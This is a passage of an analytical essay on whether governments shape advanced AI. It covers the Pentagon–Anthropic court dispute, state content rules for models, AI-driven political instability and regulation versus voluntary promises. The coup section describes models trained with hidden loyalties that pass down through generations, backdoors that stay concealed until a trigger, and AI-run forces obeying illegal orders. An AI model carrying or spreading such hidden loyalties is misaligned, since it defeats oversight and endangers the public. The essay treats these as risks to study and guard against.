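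If Liebowitz and Margolis are right that nothing much better was available, QWERTY is weak evidence that markets lock in bad products. But it is still strong evidence against a general version of Garfinkel's premise. A few manufacturers and typists settled on a layout that billions of people now use, with little government involvement. Governments mattered more for reactors and internet names because they had paid for the early work. Private investors pay for most AI development, so AI looks more like the typewriter in that respect.

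### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Advanced AI might also make political institutions much harder to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can, would make it technologically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error. They think people could also build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

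Human institutions change partly because their members die, successors reinterpret the rules, and officials sometimes disobey or rebel. An institution run by AGI systems could avoid these sources of change. Its founders could store their instructions digitally, with enough copies to correct any errors, and leave an AI system that understood what they had meant. Later systems could consult an unaltered copy of that system about hard cases. If a system's goals began to drift, the others could restart it from a saved version. The institution would also not depend on human soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders.

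All this could fail if an outside enemy destroyed the institution. Finnveden and colleagues therefore consider a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Their argument depends on enforcement because even a perfectly preserved constitution has no effect if a stronger group can ignore it. Riedel's own definition of lock-in also connects preservation with power, since it requires an AGI "singleton" (a world order with a single decision-making body at the top) whose values do not change.

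Governments would be central to lock-in on this scale, since states control most of the world's armed force. A company might conceivably build an AGI and use it to overpower them, but governments would still have mattered because they failed to prevent it. That governments matter is almost true by definition here, because a body that can enforce a settlement against everyone else for centuries is doing what a state does.

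The argument shows at most that such institutions are possible. It depends on AI systems that reliably keep the goals their makers gave them, and whether anyone can build those is an open question. It also depends on rival powers agreeing or one of them winning. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, yet in *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed it among the weakest parts of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail about how lock-in would work, but they have not shown that anyone is likely to bring it about.

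### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments and companies are already fighting over the smaller question of who decides what an army may do with a commercial AI model. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks that a machine carries out without human control.

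That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A standard clause like this can become hard to undo, because suppliers design and price their products around it, and a later administration that wanted limits would have to renegotiate with all of them.

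On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues had found it hard to imagine why a president would apply the Defense Production Act to AI.

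Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He issued the formal designations on 3 March under two different statutes.

### The reasons on each side

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had two main objections to the clause. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully offered too little protection. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

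The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say over lawful operations. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, Anthropic's limits were unnecessary, and officials worried about the company's power to interpret them. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

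Michael also wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, made a more careful case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a vital system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

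The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can replace a president but not Amodei, and a commander needs to know before a battle what the equipment will do. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Hegseth said he could easily do, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes parts for the army shouldn't be allowed to use Claude for its payroll.

OpenAI's contracts also cast doubt on whether the limits themselves were intolerable to the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The wording and the means of enforcement may differ from what Anthropic wanted. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater"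 in a leaked memo to his staff, which Lin's order describes. OpenAI has also said that companies should inform such decisions but not make them alone, which is closer to the Pentagon's view of who should have the last word.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 8 April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

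Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. No statute allowed Hegseth to make every military contractor stop dealing with the company. The evidence of a sabotage risk was also weak. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see how people use it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government's lawyers later relied on the possibility that Anthropic might poison a future version. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

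Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. A week later, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon showed no sign of softening its stance on Anthropic, although the administration was divided over the company.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how differences between the statutes affected the result.

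| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage, malicious changes, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Whether the supplier needs a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Whether the government retaliated for speech | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
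| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage", should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Otherwise, the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

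The two courts also described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin found that the usage policy for military customers was only a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The D.C. Circuit relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer may write some limits into a contract and train others into a model. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" fits trained refusals much better than a contract term.

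The ruling could affect many companies besides Anthropic. National Law Review warns that, on the majority's reading, a software firm might count as a supply-chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. If the ruling stands, AI developers will know that training a model to refuse certain tasks may lose them military business, and they may design their models accordingly. A judicial precedent can also be hard to undo, because later panels of the same court normally have to follow it.

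Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

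For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The dispute supports Garfinkel's premise in one respect, since officials cared enough about a design choice to threaten a leading company over it. But they had less control over the outcome than the Navy had over early reactors, because the Navy was the first big customer for its reactors, while the Pentagon is one of Claude's many customers. Anthropic kept both limits, and its valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion. The pressure would have been much greater if Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors had survived. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures would have reduced its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

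### Government rules on what models may say

Governments have also tried to influence the content of models' answers. In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, it can charge the supplier for removing the model.

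The order covers only what the government buys and says that officials should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. A supplier can show compliance by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The order could still affect the models the public uses, because training one model for all customers may be cheaper than training a separate one for federal agencies. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this had happened. The order is easy to reverse, since the next president can repeal it and define neutrality differently.

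China's rules go further because they apply to services for the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* came into force in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content such as incitement to overthrow the political system. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under technical guidance from February 2024, a company had to keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

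Chinese developers therefore have to consider the state's wishes while they are training a model. This is hard to explain on the follower view, because the government set its requirements while the market was still young. But the requirements are easier to undo outside China, where the government cannot enforce them. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons.

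### Companies may choose first

The argument that governments may matter is weakest for choices that companies fix before any government takes an interest. Frontier developers already write long documents, such as Anthropic's constitution, about how their models should behave, including what to refuse and whose instructions take priority. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that such rules give companies a kind of public authority, because they affect what people around the world can say and find out, although no public body authorised them. Product defaults can be just as influential, since many people never change them. These rules and defaults could become permanent without any law, as the QWERTY keyboard layout did.

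Many of these choices can still be changed. A company can rewrite its constitution and train its next model on the new version, and Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards in under three weeks when it had to. The choices would become harder to reverse if other software and models came to depend on them. Businesses might build their software around one model's behavior, or developers might train new models on the answers of old ones. Either could carry early decisions into products whose makers never considered them.

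A defender of Garfinkel can reply that a private choice lasts only while the law permits or supports it. For example, Google paid browser makers, phone companies and others more than $26 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default. In 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in 2025 he banned exclusive deals of this kind, including deals for its AI app, Gemini. AI companies also rely on trade-secret law to protect their unpublished weights and on courts to enforce their contracts with customers. Legislators could weaken either protection.

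The reply is weaker when it relies on permission alone. Governments permitted QWERTY but did not shape it, and if leaving a design alone counted as shaping it, Garfinkel's premise could never be false. The more important question is whether a government could still change the design without consequences it would find unacceptable. The Google case gives mixed evidence. The judge reopened a long-standing arrangement, but he let Google keep paying for placement and keep its Chrome browser. The premise is therefore more convincing for arrangements that need law or force to survive, such as the terms on which armies use AI, than for designs that persist through users' habits.

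Abiri gives a further reason for governments to be involved. People judge power partly by whether they see those making the rules as entitled to make them, so even a well-behaved model can provoke resistance if a company alone decides how it should behave. Meta tried to address a similar problem by setting up its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about posts on its platforms. In Abiri's view, the board can make those decisions fairer but cannot justify Meta having so much power over public debate. He wants recognised public institutions to help set the rules for AI and people to be able to challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. His argument is stronger as a case for government involvement than as a prediction of it, since social media companies faced years of public distrust over the same question and still write most of their own rules.

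## Political instability

People who think that companies have no right to set the rules for AI may become angry enough to upset the political order. Other effects of AI could also upset it. Garfinkel's third premise concerns this kind of instability. He wrote that states are the most important actors for many of the problems that would follow.

Political instability here means a serious risk that people will break the accepted rules for deciding who governs, or that states will settle a dispute by force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) uses a narrower definition, which covers civil wars and reversals of democracy but not wars between states. Its model, based on data from countries worldwide from 1955 to 2003, could predict with over 80% accuracy which countries would become unstable two years later. Political institutions predicted instability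 better than economic conditions did, and partial democracies split between hostile factions were especially fragile. These findings from before the age of AI give Garfinkel's premise some support, because they suggest that the same shock can bring down one state but not another.

AI could cause instability by at least four routes, and the state plays a different part in each.

| Route | What happens | The state's part |
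|---|---|---|
| Economic disruption | Workers lose jobs or income, and some turn to unrest | Responder |
| War between rival powers | One power attacks to stop another from gaining a decisive lead in AI | Source and target |
| Seizure of power | A few people use AI to take control without needing many supporters | Target, and also the source if the plotters hold office |
| Erosion of dependence | The state needs its citizens' work, taxes and military service less | Source, mostly without anyone intending it |

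### Job losses and unrest

In 1830, farm workers in southern England smashed threshing machines, which had taken over much of their winter work. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements for farms to work out where the machines had spread. Parishes with the machines were much more likely to see riots. Because parishes that rioted might have differed in other ways, Caprettini and Voth also looked at soil suited to wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, and found that it predicted riots too.

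The British state decided the outcome of the unrest over threshing machines, though it had not invented the machines. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, but the authorities commuted most of those sentences and hanged 19. They also transported nearly 500 people to Australia. Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), found that reformers had done better in the 1831 election in places close to the riots.

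Evidence that AI is putting people out of work is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records for millions of Americans. It finds that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after accounting for firm-wide shocks. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. The falls were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it.

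In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), however, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on workers' pay or hours. They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1% on either measure. Yale University's Budget Lab reported the same year that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it had in the early years of the internet.

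These findings can all be true. People in their early twenties make up a small part of the workforce, so if companies stop hiring beginners, the average across all workers barely changes. Denmark and the United States also have different labour markets. Higher interest rates and the end of a technology hiring boom might partly explain the American decline, though the adjustment for firm-wide shocks makes that less likely. None of the studies found unemployment on a scale that would threaten a government. But they all describe the effects of early chatbots, so they are weak evidence about agents that can carry out long tasks alone.

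### The 2026 US midterms

AI became a mass political issue in the United States before it caused mass unemployment. In an NBC News exit poll for the elections of 3 November 2026, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. About three-quarters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

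AI came last of the five issues in the poll, well behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%, as Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports. The poll therefore does not show that AI was the main reason people voted as they did. Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026) reports that only 16% of Americans had named AI as a policy priority in September, though this was more than twice the share in December. The two figures for AI differ partly because the questions differed. A voter who does not mention AI unprompted may still call it a major factor when a pollster asks about it.

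Sources give different figures for how many local measures against data centres passed. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) says voters approved 44, while the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says more than 40. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) suggests that US states voted for bans, but individual towns and counties held the votes.

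The most careful count comes from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections. Voters decided 41 measures and favoured limits on data centres in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them.

| Result on 3 November | Number of measures |
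|---|---|
| Full bans approved | 5 |
| Partial bans approved | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums approved | 3 |
| Rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees approved | 5 |
| Advisory votes against data centres approved | 2 |
| Rezonings and other steps in favour of data centres defeated | 6 |
| Advisory votes in favour of data centres defeated | 7 |
| Proposed restriction defeated (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

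The higher numbers probably come in part from counting every industry defeat as a new restriction. Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), labels each outcome "restrict" or "allow" regardless of what a yes vote meant, and a reporter could easily misread "restrict" as "approved a restriction". Some votes were also still uncounted on election night, but National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms that officials have since counted all 41.

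These places were not a random sample. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Ohio alone held 21 of the votes and that citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures. National surveys point the same way, though by smaller margins than most of the local votes.

The measures also restrain the industry less than one might expect from the score of 40 to 1. National Law Review notes that many apply only to large sites, typically those using more than 25 megawatts, and that US state law often protects projects that already have approval. Sites with permits and power may gain value because new competitors will find it harder to build. Statewide action would matter more. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that Texas, whose incoming governor campaigned on a moratorium, accounts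 for about a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due by 2030.

### Electricity bills and fear of AI

People can oppose a data centre because they worry about advanced AI or because water is short. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 Americans to explain their views in their own words. Environmental harm was the most common concern, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%. Broad distrust of AI and its industry came to 13%, and utility costs to 10%. The survey is too small to rank the last two with much confidence.

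Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. Voters may be blaming data centres for too much of the rise in their bills. Rob Gramlich, a power markets consultant quoted by Broadband Breakfast, called them "one of 20 things" raising bills, alongside the replacement of equipment that is about 70 years old.

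Some of the anger is about AI itself. Guardrails Alliance, a political committee allied with the Democrats, ran focus groups and polls during the campaign and found the strongest opposition to data centres built specifically for AI, its representative said in Holzman's *How to Channel Voters' Anxieties About Data Centers*. The group wants Democrats to campaign on AI, so this result suited it. But independent polling by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos also found in October that most Americans think AI is bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). People may think this because of job losses, surveillance or the wealth of technology executives, without worrying about agents escaping their tests.

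A legislature could satisfy most of the voters who opposed data centres without passing any rule on AI safety. Officials can answer anger over electricity bills with a tariff that makes large users pay for the power lines they need, and by March such tariffs were in place or pending in 36 US states. After one took effect in Ohio, the utility cut its forecast of demand from large users from 30 gigawatts to 13. A government regulator therefore helped to cause a big change in what the industry expected to build, but the tariff does nothing to make AI models safer. Safety bills are likely in the new Congress, but the exit polls do not show that voters elected it to pass them.

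The election results weaken one argument for the follower view, that the industry's money will keep politicians from opposing it. Elon Musk alone spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favoured AI, according to Mother Jones, but Democrats won both houses. In Oregon, a city in Ohio, opponents of limits spent more than $300,000 and lost. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promoted the state as a centre of AI development. He announced a halt to new data-centre permits as the backlash grew, but still lost. However, corruption and prices also hurt Republicans, and rules about land are easier to win locally than rules about how a developer trains its models.

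The midterms were reassuring as a test of political stability. People who felt that companies had ignored them collected signatures and voted, and officials counted the votes. Most of the English labourers of 1830 did not have that option.

### War and sabotage between rival powers

A rival government may fear an AI project far more than any local resident does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, considers a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Their argument runs as follows:

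1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others.
2. A state that built it and lost control of it could endanger everyone.
3. Either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, so a rival would have reason to stop the project early.
4. It could do so with spies, cyberattacks on training runs, attacks on power supplies or, as a last resort, missiles aimed at data centres.
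5. Knowing this, each state would hold back from a bid for sole control.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes the situation among the great powers. To keep deterrence stable, the paper recommends that states make clear which acts would bring which response, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to be sure that nobody is rushing to gain dominance.

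A simple calculation shows what the threat depends on. Let p be the chance that a rival's project, left alone, ends in domination or loss of control, L the loss if it does, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the expected cost of the sabotage, including any war it starts. Attacking looks worthwhile if

s × p × L > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 1,000, C is 80, s is 0.5 and p is 0.2. The left side is 100, so the rival attacks. If the project's owner spreads its computers across many hidden sites and s falls to 0.3, the left side drops to 60 and the threat is no longer credible. If s stays at 0.5 but spies estimate p at 0.2 when it is really 0.02, the rival still attacks, even though C is 80 and the expected loss it avoids is only 10. Deterrence therefore depends on projects being easy to see and damage, but their owners have good reasons to hide and protect them.

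Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a programme whose danger is uncertain. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted that rivals could tell when the decisive moment was near or be confident that a strike would do more than delay the project. Defenders of MAIM can answer that deterrence has never required certainty, and that a data centre drawing as much power as a city is hard to hide.

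Past attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was less successful. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined nuclear weapons programme.

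Private companies own most of the likely targets, and their security affects how easily an enemy could sabotage those targets. But a company cannot promise another country's army that the company's own government will hold back, or decide how to respond to a missile. Garfinkel's premise that governments matter even if private firms lead AI development is therefore very strong here, though not reassuring, because governments would also launch the attacks.

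### Seizure of power by a small group

A coup usually needs many people to obey, and any of them may refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Within about three hours, 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and noted that citizens had resisted and that soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

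Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out three dangers from systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

The most direct risk is that AI systems will be openly loyal to one leader. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country under threat rushes to replace soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the leader, without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. The robots later carry out an illegal order that human troops might have refused.

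AI systems could also be loyal in secret. A chief executive who had replaced most of an AI company's engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next one it helped to build, until models with the hidden loyalty were running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a behaviour until a trigger appears, which makes the idea less speculative. However, they put the behaviour there deliberately, and nobody has used such a model in a coup.

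Finally, a few people might keep the best systems for themselves. They could use them to design new weapons without human staff who might alert the public, or to hack into an army's existing robots. Forethought points out that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions, because the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three ways plotters might use these advantages. They could take control of an existing army, build a private force, or win an election and use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The third would resemble the recent decline of several democracies, except that the leader would need fewer civil servants to cooperate.

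The case depends on AI far more capable than today's, as Forethought acknowledges. It also depends on armies giving that AI real weapons, and generals have their own reasons to distrust robots that answer only to a president. A plot would be much harder if several developers had equally good systems, since other groups could use theirs to detect or resist it. Forethought accepts that a single leading project would be more dangerous, but thinks a serious risk would remain even with several.

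It asks developers to include rules against helping with coups in both their models and their government contracts. It asks governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, however, a developer might lose defence contracts for training its models to refuse to help with coups. The Pentagon does at least use several suppliers. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with major technology companies to run commercial AI on its classified networks.

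### A state that needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people might lose control of the state without a coup, a war or a power-seeking AI system. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

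AI could gradually weaken the second reason. A company replaces workers with AI because its competitors have done so, and tax revenue comes to depend more on AI and less on wages. A ministry replaces clerks to save money, and an army replaces recruits to keep up with a rival. Each step may be sensible, but by the end a government could ignore a general strike because it would no longer need the strikers' work. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area spread to others. AI owners can use their wealth to influence law and culture, and these changes can then speed up the replacement of people.

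This outcome belongs under political instability because the arrangements that keep a government accountable to its people would be failing, and the state could be strong enough to block later attempts to repair them. It does not fit the usual meaning of "instability" well, since such a state might look calm, with no riots and no change of leader.

Oil offers a partial test, since a government funded by oil revenue needs less tax from its people. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that depended on oil tended to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions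 can survive when a government needs less tax from its people. However, Norway still needs its people to work and serve in its army, so it has never faced the full problem.

Critics can also object that citizens would keep their votes and could use them to claim a share of the new wealth. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil money since 1982, and a lobbyist quoted by Broadband Breakfast proposed something similar for people who live near data centres. But votes would be enough only if officials still had to respect election results when nobody could strike, withhold taxes or refuse an order. The objection therefore depends on democracy working under conditions that no past democracy has faced.

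If one company decides not to automate a task, its competitors can still automate it. Only a state can set rules for all companies, or require people to remain in charge of courts and armies. But the state would also be under pressure to automate its own work, so it can't be relied on to keep people in charge.

### Stronger governments and abuse of power

Garfinkel claimed that states are the most important actors in such cases, but they may not make things better. Governments control armies, police and tax offices, so an official who wants to abuse power already has most of the means, and more control over AI may supply the rest. For example, a law that let a president run the leading AI project would protect the country from a reckless chief executive but give the president the exclusive access that Forethought fears.

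In 2026, US officials gave critics some grounds for concern with the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November President Trump personally lobbied the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to reinstate its chief executive, and that the board did so. He needed no new AI law to do this. In each case, officials pressured the AI industry with few formal limits on their actions, though none of these acts resembles a coup.

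But a president is only one part of a state. Strengthening the state can also mean strengthening its courts, legislatures and local governments. Judge Lin, for example, ruled against a Cabinet secretary. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats who will run congressional committees from January plan to investigate both federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance and the president's intervention at Nvidia. Forethought similarly wants both the legislature and the executive to understand frontier AI better, but advises against a single centralised project unless other risks make one necessary.

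On this view, the kind of control matters more than the amount. An inspector gains no military power by examining a company's model for hidden loyalties. A law that requires judges to approve some uses of military AI strengthens government in one sense while making it harder to abuse. However, even the power to forbid carries a danger, because an official could threaten to block a company's product unless the company does them a favour.

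The reply is weakest where one party or person controls every branch, as in China, but it also has limits in the United States. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about much of the Pentagon's conduct. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, and Congress could investigate Trump's call to Nvidia only after the board had given in. Judges and legislators also depend on others to carry out their decisions. South Korea's parliament stopped Yoon partly because the soldiers outside were reluctant to stop the legislators. A country that gave such work to machines would need to decide beforehand whose orders the machines obey.

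## Binding rules and voluntary promises

If a country decides in advance whose orders its AI systems will obey, it needs a way to hold companies and officials to that decision. Garfinkel's fourth premise is that private actors alone cannot supply certain remedies, including binding safety regulation. Only states can make law, so the premise is worth debating only if it means that companies' voluntary promises cannot do what a law would.

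A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties, and it applies whether or not the firm agrees. Voluntary commitments, like the four Anthropic made after the Fable 5 directive, are not backed by penalties.

### Why promises between rivals can unravel

Suppose two AI developers are preparing to release models, and each can either test carefully or go fast. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

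| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | Company 3, rival 3 | Company 1, rival 4 |
| Company goes fast | Company 4, rival 1 | Company 2, rival 2 |

Both companies would rather be careful and get 3 each than go fast and get 2 each. But each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival goes fast. So both go fast and get 2. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. If the companies promise each other to be careful, the payoffs stay the same, so each still gains by breaking the promise.

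A fine changes the payoffs. If a regulator catches a share p of breaches and charges F for each, a company that goes fast expects to pay p × F. It then gets 4 − pF against a careful rival, where being careful would have earned it 3, and 2 − pF against a fast one, where being careful would have earned it 1. In both cases being careful is better once

p × F > 1

If the regulator catches a quarter of breaches, the fine must exceed 4, the most a company can earn in the whole game. If it catches one in a hundred, the fine must exceed 100, and the company may be unable to pay that much. Better inspection therefore deters breaches as much as heavier penalties do, and it is often easier to defend in court.

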